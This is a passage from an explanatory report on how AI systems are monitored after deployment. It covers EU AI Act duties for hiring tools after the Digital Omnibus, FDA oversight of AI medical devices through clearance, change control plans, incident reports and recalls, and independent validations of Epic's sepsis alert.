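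Connected systems are harder still, as another of CERRE's examples shows. A hospital uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second program uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a given score now means something slightly different, so the ward program may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. No single program has undergone a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", which surely includes this case, but they can do so only if they know about one another's updates.

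### Who judges the tool and who holds the data

For the hiring tool, the vendor identifies the risks, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. No outsider has to look at the documentation unless an authority asks for it. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess hiring tools, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity to do so.

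Outside assessment would help only if the assessors used suitable methods. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu question whether some existing procedures suit AI systems. They also argue that because the Act relies on older product laws, its classification does not adequately account for risks specific to AI.

The vendor may also lack the data it needs to monitor the tool. It can see how the tool ranks people if it runs the tool on its own servers, but the retailer knows whom it interviewed, whom it hired and how they performed. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect relevant data, which "may be provided by deployers". Article 26 requires the retailer to inform the vendor "where relevant" and to report risks and serious incidents. Neither article clearly requires the retailer to supply routine data on outcomes. A vendor that wants this data would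 be wise to ask for it in the sales contract.

Checking whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing which applicants belong to it, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion or health. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended this exception to deployers. The exception does not oblige the retailer to look for bias, and the data must not go to other parties. The retailer could therefore discover a disparity and presumably report the overall result, but the vendor could not use this exception to obtain the underlying records and check for itself.

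The Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation must consider whom the system will affect, how it might harm those people and what they can do about it. The European Commission's *Article 27* places this duty on certain deployers, not the provider. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some other deployers such as banks and insurers. A bank that uses a credit model would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary retailer with a hiring tool would not, even though the tool could exclude people from work.

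This division makes some sense, because the deployer knows its applicants and procedures better than the provider. But deployers who must do the assessment send the results to the market surveillance authority, and the Act does not require them to send the provider a copy. A risk that a city's personnel department identifies might therefore never reach the provider's risk management or monitoring plan. Equality bodies can obtain documents about a system, but since the Omnibus they have had to make requests under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority. They keep any powers under other laws to ask companies directly.

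Article 85 helps with some of these gaps by letting anyone who has grounds to think that a company has infringed the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain without waiting for the vendor or the retailer to report it, but will rarely know how the tool ranked the other applicants.

### The critique of 2021 and the final Act

Many of these weaknesses were visible from the start. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, analysed the Commission's first proposal as a system of auditing. They argued that its two main checks complement each other. The conformity assessment examines what a system is for and how its developers built it, while monitoring adds evidence about its effects on people. They called the combination "a coordinated and robust basis" for enforcement, but asked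 for improvements or clarification in seven areas. The final Act met some of these requests:

| Area | Objection in 2021 | The Act now |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | No one can guarantee data completely free of errors | Partly met: data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and standards are to supply the detail |
| Scope | The definition of AI covered very different kinds of software, and the high-risk list omitted insurance premiums | Largely met: the definition now turns on a system's ability to infer outputs from inputs, and the list includes life and health insurance; military AI remains outside the Act |
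| Precise terms | Causes of incidents are hard to establish, and "significant changes" to older systems had no clear threshold | Partly met: providers can send an incomplete first report, but the threshold remains vague |
| Procedure | The proposal gave no minimum period for keeping logs and no interval for audits by notified bodies | Partly met: the minimum for logs is six months, but the audits are still only "periodic" |
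| Institutions | The Commission had too much control over the European AI Board, and nobody checked voluntary codes of conduct | Partly met: a member state's representative chairs the board, but the codes still need no independent check |
| Conflicting values | Providers had no guidance on choosing between accuracy and privacy, or between definitions of fairness | Not met: providers must document technical trade-offs, but the Act does not settle them |
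| Checks on providers | Most providers would assess themselves, out of public view | Not met for most uses on the Act's list, including hiring |

The two unmet requests matter most for the hiring tool. The vendor chooses what fairness means, within the limits of discrimination law, and then judges whether its own tool is fair. In 2021, Mökander and colleagues saw some reason for this, because expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop and providers were best placed to intervene early in a system's design. But they also pointed out that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. They suggested that providers publish their assessments, including the trade-offs they had made, or that independent auditors make ad hoc checks of providers' quality management. The final Act requires neither for hiring tools, but it includes the fundamental rights impact assessment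 and the right to complain, which the proposal lacked.

### What applies after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems were not ready on time. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's list, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

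The postponement covers only the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk, set the requirements for them and impose duties on providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment, monitoring, incident reports and the authorities' powers kept their general starting date of 2 August 2026. That date makes little difference to a hiring tool for now, because until the classification applies, the tool is not legally high-risk and an authority has no high-risk requirements to check it against.

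Even in December 2027, the rules will not cover every tool. A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the vendor may keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but other systems have no final deadline. This could discourage vendors from fixing bias in old tools, because a vendor that redesigns a tool to fix it may have to comply with the whole Act, while a vendor that leaves the tool alone does not.

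Harmonised standards are meant to make the Act's broad requirements more concrete. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows a standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. These standards were still delayed when lawmakers adopted the Omnibus in July. If they remain unavailable, a provider of biometric systems will need a notified body unless the Commission has issued its own specifications. A vendor of hiring tools will still assess itself, relying only on the Act's wording and any guidance the Commission has published.

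The Commission was originally required to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 72*). The European Union reasoned that providers need flexibility to design monitoring around their own organisation. Vendors of hiring tools may get the template only three months before they need a plan. If they all measure different things, an authority will find it hard to compare their tools.

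### A study of 480 incidents

Because the duties are not yet in force for these systems, nobody can say how well they work. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) offers some indirect evidence. The study began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. It used automated text analysis to look for signs that organisations had taken the steps set out in the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

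In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases brought the other 456 to light. Some form of recall, suspension or removal followed in 57.5% of the incidents, typically after harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

Mumtaz and colleagues attach most importance to their comparison of internally detected incidents with the rest. They rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents (about 21 of 24) as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, against 5.3% of the others (about 24 of 456). They acknowledge that 24 is a small number and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that, when rating compliance with Article 72, they used how an incident came to light as one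 sign of monitoring. An incident caught by internal monitoring was therefore likely to count as compliant almost by definition, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether monitoring improves compliance.

The 77.1% should also be read with caution, because the analysis searched for keywords in public reports, and a news story about a biased hiring tool is unlikely to describe the vendor's monitoring. Nobody has yet checked the automated ratings against those of legal experts, as Mumtaz and colleagues recommend. They also point out that problems which companies find and fix quietly rarely enter the database, so the true share of problems detected internally is probably higher than 5%.

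None of these incidents could have breached Article 72, because the study was published before August 2026, when the article was originally due to apply. Some occurred outside the EU, where the Act might never have applied. The label "non-compliant" therefore means that the public record of an incident shows no sign of something the Act will later require of high-risk systems in the EU. The figure could still be a useful baseline. Researchers could repeat the study a few years after December 2027, with experts checking the ratings and with access to the reports that authorities receive, to see whether companies are finding more of their own failures.

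## AI medical devices in the United States

The American rules for medical devices have a long track record, while the EU's rules for high-risk systems have almost none yet. Companies have sold AI-enabled devices in the United States since 1995, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. One federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews most of these devices before sale, collects reports of harm once they are in use, and can order a recall. It aims to oversee a device over its "total product life cycle", from design to the end of its use.

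The US system looks like a good candidate for a single assurance process because one agency, the FDA, is involved at every stage. The FDA also publishes data on approvals, injuries and recalls, so researchers can check how much evidence passes between the stages.

### Clearance by equivalence

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Many devices in the lowest class and some in the middle one can go on sale without a review. The rest usually take one of three routes:

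| Route | Which devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | Devices with the highest risk | The same, usually with evidence from clinical trials |

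Nearly all AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, in which a company compares its device with one already on sale, known as the predicate. For example, a company with a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans could pick an older bleed detector. It would then have to show that its program has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective, and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question. A comparison on stored scans may be enough. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that clearance does not require prospective testing, in which researchers design a study first and then follow new patients.

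This is sensible when the predicate has a good record, since another full trial would cost a lot and probably teach little. But the predicate may also have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, they could link only 34 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. New drugs, by contrast, need clinical trials before approval.

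The count probably misses some studies, because the team found the trials through identification numbers in the FDA's public summaries. Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. Accurate measurements may be enough for a program that only measures the volume of a heart chamber, but a bleed detector helps patients only if doctors treat them sooner or better as a result.

A hospital needs to know whether the program will find bleeds in its own patients, on its own scanners, with its own staff reading the alerts, and 510(k) clearance does not establish this. The hospital also needs a reliable detection rate from earlier tests to compare its results with, and clearance by equivalence does not guarantee that one exists.

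### Changes planned in advance

A company that wants to change a device after clearance generally has to apply again, for instance with a new 510(k), which is awkward for software that its maker could improve every few months. The FDA therefore lets the company include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes future changes, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. The company can then make each change in the plan without another application, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces these plans to a 2019 proposal, which Congress wrote into law in 2022.

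According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the agency expects changes to be specific, limited and verifiable, and they must stay within the device's intended use. The company should state how often it will update the device, whether updates happen automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 authorised plans for four elements. The table shows what each element might contain for the invented bleed detector, and how many of the 43 plans reported it.

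| Element | In the bleed detector's plan | Share of real plans reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain once a year and add two named brands of scanner | 90% |
| Test protocol | Test each version on 1,000 scans from patients outside the training data; release it only if it finds at least 92% of bleeds and does no worse than the last version in any age group | 83% |
| Impact assessment | More hospitals can use the program, but training on new scanners could worsen results on old ones, so test both | 72% |
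| Notice to users | Revise the instructions and show the new accuracy figures on screen | 74% |

If next year's version finds 94% of bleeds and passes the other tests, the company can release it at once. If it finds only 91%, the plan does not cover that version, and the company has to improve it or submit a new application. The company would also need a new application if it wanted the program to detect tumours as well. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for a device to keep learning by itself, or for its maker to replace the model without limits.

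Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers updated Fibresolve under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease that it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The developers also had to check that the new version was not inferior to the old one in particular groups of patients.

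Here the original test and the later ones cover the same claims, and an outside authority has agreed to the thresholds in advance. The vendor of a hiring tool in the EU could also plan its updates, but the vendor would assess the plan itself.

Few companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They call this a missed opportunity and suspect that there are unidentified barriers. Inexperience does not seem to be the main one, because companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans. Timing may explain part of the low uptake, since the FDA authorised the first plan in late 2023 and finalised its guidance only in December 2024. Some companies may also have no updates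 planned that would justify the work.

Hospitals may not always notice an update made under a plan. Among the plans that described how to notify users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, which a radiologist who has used a program for two years is unlikely to reread. Plans also used notices in the software (33%) and direct messages (30%), and many combined methods.

A change control plan also mainly covers changes that the company makes, and it does not detect drift. If a hospital starts to treat older patients, the plan might permit retraining the device for them, but somebody first has to notice that its results have worsened.

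### Reports of injuries and malfunctions

The FDA's main source of information about devices in use is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to it. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if they must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

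*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of what this system reveals about AI. It covers 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance and the 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to them. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of these reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. However, its table shows that the four product categories with the most reports contain 776 of the 943, or 82%, which suggests that the figure for AI is lower than stated. With either figure, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

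Most of the reports concern two products, a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unsafe, because the products may have many users or unusually conscientious manufacturers. MAUDE does not record how often a device is used. Conversely, a remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

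Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, which matters for AI because a program can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The date is missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

Even a complete report may not establish what went wrong. The data include two deaths, both of users of the glucose monitor, but according to the narratives the device was not responsible for either. In another case, software that analyses blood flow in the heart gave a negative result for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. Nobody independently investigates such cases before they enter the database, so researchers have to rely on the manufacturer's account.

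Some failures do not show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. A doctor who sees one of the 70 healthy patients has nothing to report, because one in five patients given that score would be healthy even if the device's estimate were correct.

The failure is obvious once somebody combines the 100 results. If the predictions were right, about 80 patients would have the disease, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 patients, assuming independent cases. A count of 30 is more than twelve standard deviations too low, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

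More diligent reporting would not solve this. Even if doctors reported all 70 healthy patients, the FDA could not tell whether the device's predictions were wrong without knowing how many people had received an 80% risk score, which MAUDE does not record. If 350 people had received that score, 70 of them should be healthy when the device is working perfectly. Somebody has to follow every patient, or a proper sample, and compare predictions with outcomes. Statistical methods for detecting drift need this kind of data.

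Other problems go unreported because nobody regards them as malfunctions. Doctors who find a program useless may just ignore it. Price adds in a law review article, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, that a hospital that notices worse results for a particular group of patients has no obvious way to tell other hospitals.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. The updates would also cover performance in different groups and whether similar patients get similar results. The agency would get regular evidence about groups of patients for the first time, but it would still depend on companies to look for their own failures. A more radical option is a label, like the nutrition facts on food, stating which populations the developer used for training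 and testing. A doctor in California could then see, for example, that a device had been tested only on middle-aged men in New York.

### Recalls and clinical studies

A recall is the clearest sign that a problem found in use has led to action. Under US device law, a recall can mean correcting a device, for example with a software fix, or removing it from the market. Companies start most recalls themselves. Two studies have examined whether devices with weaker clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled.

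Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Of these events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for over three years.

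*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

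The raw recall rate is three times as high for devices without a study as for those with one, but the gap is much smaller in a statistical model by Ren and colleagues that adjusts for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year is 4.9% without a study (95% credible interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). If the model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The gap is smaller partly because the model is designed to pull weak effects towards zero, which reduces the risk of reading too much into 43 recalls.

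The paper's main conclusion is about devices with missing information, whose estimated hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time) was 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with either a slightly lower hazard or a much higher one. Ren and colleagues used a fairly loose standard of evidence, requiring only that their model give at least an 80% probability to the direction of an association.

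Neither study can establish that running a clinical study prevents recalls, because companies choose whether to run one, and a company that does may also write better software and train its customers more carefully. The type of product also matters. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. A recall for an overheating part is unrelated to how well the company validated the algorithm. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, but such companies may also sell more units and have larger departments that look for faults.

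Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because careful manufacturers may recall devices for minor faults, and serious faults can go undiscovered when a manufacturer is careless. Both studies suggest that more testing catches more problems before sale, as would be expected, but their figures can't be used to estimate the size of the benefit.

Ren and colleagues' data also bear on whether public monitoring leads to recalls. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries, and found no match in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Matching by name can miss reports, and a company may learn of a fault from a phone call or its own tests. Still, an outsider watching these public records would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

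Many of the recorded problems concerned how people used the devices. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, such as someone using the software in a way the manufacturer had not expected. Tests before sale are least likely to find these problems, because testers usually follow the instructions.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI makes it harder for the FDA to review devices before release and to monitor them afterward. A bleed detector gives one of a few possible answers, so a company can count how often it is right. Accuracy is harder to measure for a system that writes free-text reports or talks to patients, because its possible outputs are not limited to a short list.

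On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices and asked for comments by 19 October. When announcing the paper, FDA (2026) acknowledged that these devices may create risks that other medical software does not. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to them.

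Under the paper's approach, a device's risk would depend partly on how independently it acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range from a program that only gives a health risk score to one that prescribes medication by itself. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) groups the paper's 26 questions by topic. They also cover "competency-based" evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards, AI agents, and master files for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many companies build their products. A master file is a confidential file that a supplier submits to the FDA so that its customers can refer to it in their applications.

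The most important question for the link between testing and monitoring is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The agency has not yet decided. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper proposes no policy changes and does not address whether existing law would allow its ideas.

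The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One came from ATA Action, a telemedicine lobbying group. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the group wants manufacturers to be accountable for their devices, and that it supports change control plans and joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision.

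An earlier FDA request, in 2025, asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and the responses showed disagreement over who should do the monitoring. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that the manufacturers' association AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and argued that existing quality rules already provide for surveillance. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked for monitoring standards for vendors, in proportion to risk, and pointed to the lack of infrastructure for this work. Each side has a point, since manufacturers and hospitals hold different parts of the evidence, as the software company and the bank did with the credit model.

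In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the think tank Paragon Institute, Coleman (2025) proposes a compromise that would concentrate AI-specific monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leave the others to the general rules for medical devices. This would save a lot of work, but regulators would have to define "unpredictable" carefully, because a perfectly predictable device can still be badly wrong, like the one in Babic and colleagues' example that gives everyone 80%.

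### A contract to monitor devices in hospitals

The FDA has also begun to pay for better monitoring. In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already described the project at a Las Vegas conference in November. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to measure how devices perform over time, but gave no timetable or contract value and named no hospitals.

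*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals for an advisory group until March 2027 and analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use. It will then publish independent evaluations and interactive dashboards. If the hospitals supply predictions together with outcomes, ECRI could find failures that MAUDE cannot reveal. A miscalibrated device would be noticeable after a few hundred patients, and comparing hospitals could show whether the fault lay in the device or in how one hospital used it.

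However, the hospitals that volunteer may not be typical, because they probably have good data systems and staff who already pay attention to AI. The devices that most need monitoring may be in hospitals that have neither.

ECRI also runs a voluntary network for reporting problems with medical devices, which it extended to AI in 2026. ECRI says its staff investigate each report and share their findings with the person who sent it. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, plans to let health systems share their own performance results through a national registry of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*.

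None of these organisations can order a company to fix or withdraw a device. Yesil describes the ECRI project as building infrastructure, with no immediate enforcement. The FDA would have to decide how to respond to the results, and nothing published about the contract specifies which results would oblige it to review a clearance. Within a hospital, Schabacker wants the question "Who has the authority?" settled before anyone switches a device on. The hospital must decide who can override the device at once, who can suspend it across a whole department, and who determines when it is safe to use again.

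### Lighter review in exchange for monitoring

The case for accepting more uncertainty before sale depends on how harm accumulates. The expected harm from a hidden fault is roughly the probability that the device has one, multiplied by the number of patients per month, the share of them the fault would harm, and the number of months until somebody stops it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the bleed detector has a serious fault that reviewers missed. The detector scans 1,000 patients a month, the fault would harm 1% of them, and it takes 24 months for somebody to discover and stop it. The expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 24, or 4.8 patients.

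If better monitoring cut the 24 months to six, the FDA could accept an 8% chance of a fault and the expected harm would still be 4.8 patients. Companies would then need less evidence before sale, and patients would get useful devices earlier. Delay also harms patients, such as one who dies of a bleed that a better program would have caught. The argument is particularly strong for generative AI, because no test before sale can cover everything patients and doctors will ask of it.

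The calculation depends on effective monitoring. Lighter review takes effect on the day the FDA adopts it, whereas ECRI is still recruiting hospitals. Under current reporting, some faults might go undetected for as long as the device is in use, so the number of months would have no useful upper limit. The typical 15 months from authorisation to recall cannot be used in the formula either, because that figure excludes faults that never led to a recall.

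Monitoring also cannot replace every kind of test. If the bleed detector marks a scan as normal, the doctor may not look at it again, so a missed bleed may be discovered late or never. In a study before sale, specialists can examine every scan, including those the program marked normal. Some harm is irreversible, and patients treated in the first months would bear more of the risk, probably without knowing that the device had received a lighter review.

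Financial incentives are another obstacle. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward clearance, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not there is evidence that patients benefit. A company with clearance therefore has little financial reason to fund a study that might produce unfavourable results. Injured patients can sue, but the FDA's authorisation route for a device affects which claims a court will hear.

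Lee and colleagues suggest a clearance that expires unless the company supplies confirming data. For example, a company with a two-year clearance for a bleed detector would have to show, with data from real patients, that the device finds as many bleeds as the company promised. If the company did nothing, it would lose the right to sell the device, so the FDA would no longer have to discover and prove a fault before acting. The agency would need to set the required evidence at the start, or it would end up negotiating with the company at every expiry date. It would also need to be willing to let a popular device's clearance lapse, which gets harder once hundreds of hospitals rely on the device.

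## A hospital sepsis alert and the gap between test and monitoring results

A clearance that expires unless data confirm the device's performance in use would only work if hospitals could measure that performance. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert installed in hundreds of US hospitals, is a well-studied example of how difficult that can be. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

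More than half of US hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems. Epic's sepsis model uses those records to give each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, doctors and nurses get an alert.

### Epic's figures and the Michigan study

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015 and released it in 2018, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

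In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined records of about 38,500 hospital stays by nearly 28,000 adults in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. At Michigan's threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight people to find one case.

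University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

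Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had not first tuned the model to their hospital and had used a low threshold. The objection about tuning is reasonable, but the one about the threshold is weaker, because 6 was within Epic's recommended range and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also could not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

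Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much depends on timing. They analysed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan three times, each time counting a different set of predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
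| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A model that uses those orders as inputs can score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried, but an alert that works only after the doctor has noticed is of little use. Earlier predictions also use less data, which could explain part of the drop.

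The alert had similar problems at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, whose patients were mostly Hispanic or Black. The alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common.

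### The second version

Epic released a new version in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the published study did not prompt the project. The new version uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction.

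In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than the old version's 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

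False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. The team did not study whether the alert saves lives. They note that several less widely used models, such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, generally have better reported accuracy.

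Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per patient, the highest before sepsis or, if the patient never developed it, during the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they judged the model repeatedly through the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one. When the team simulated muting the alert for eight hours after it fired, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, more useful ones.

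### Approval and local checks

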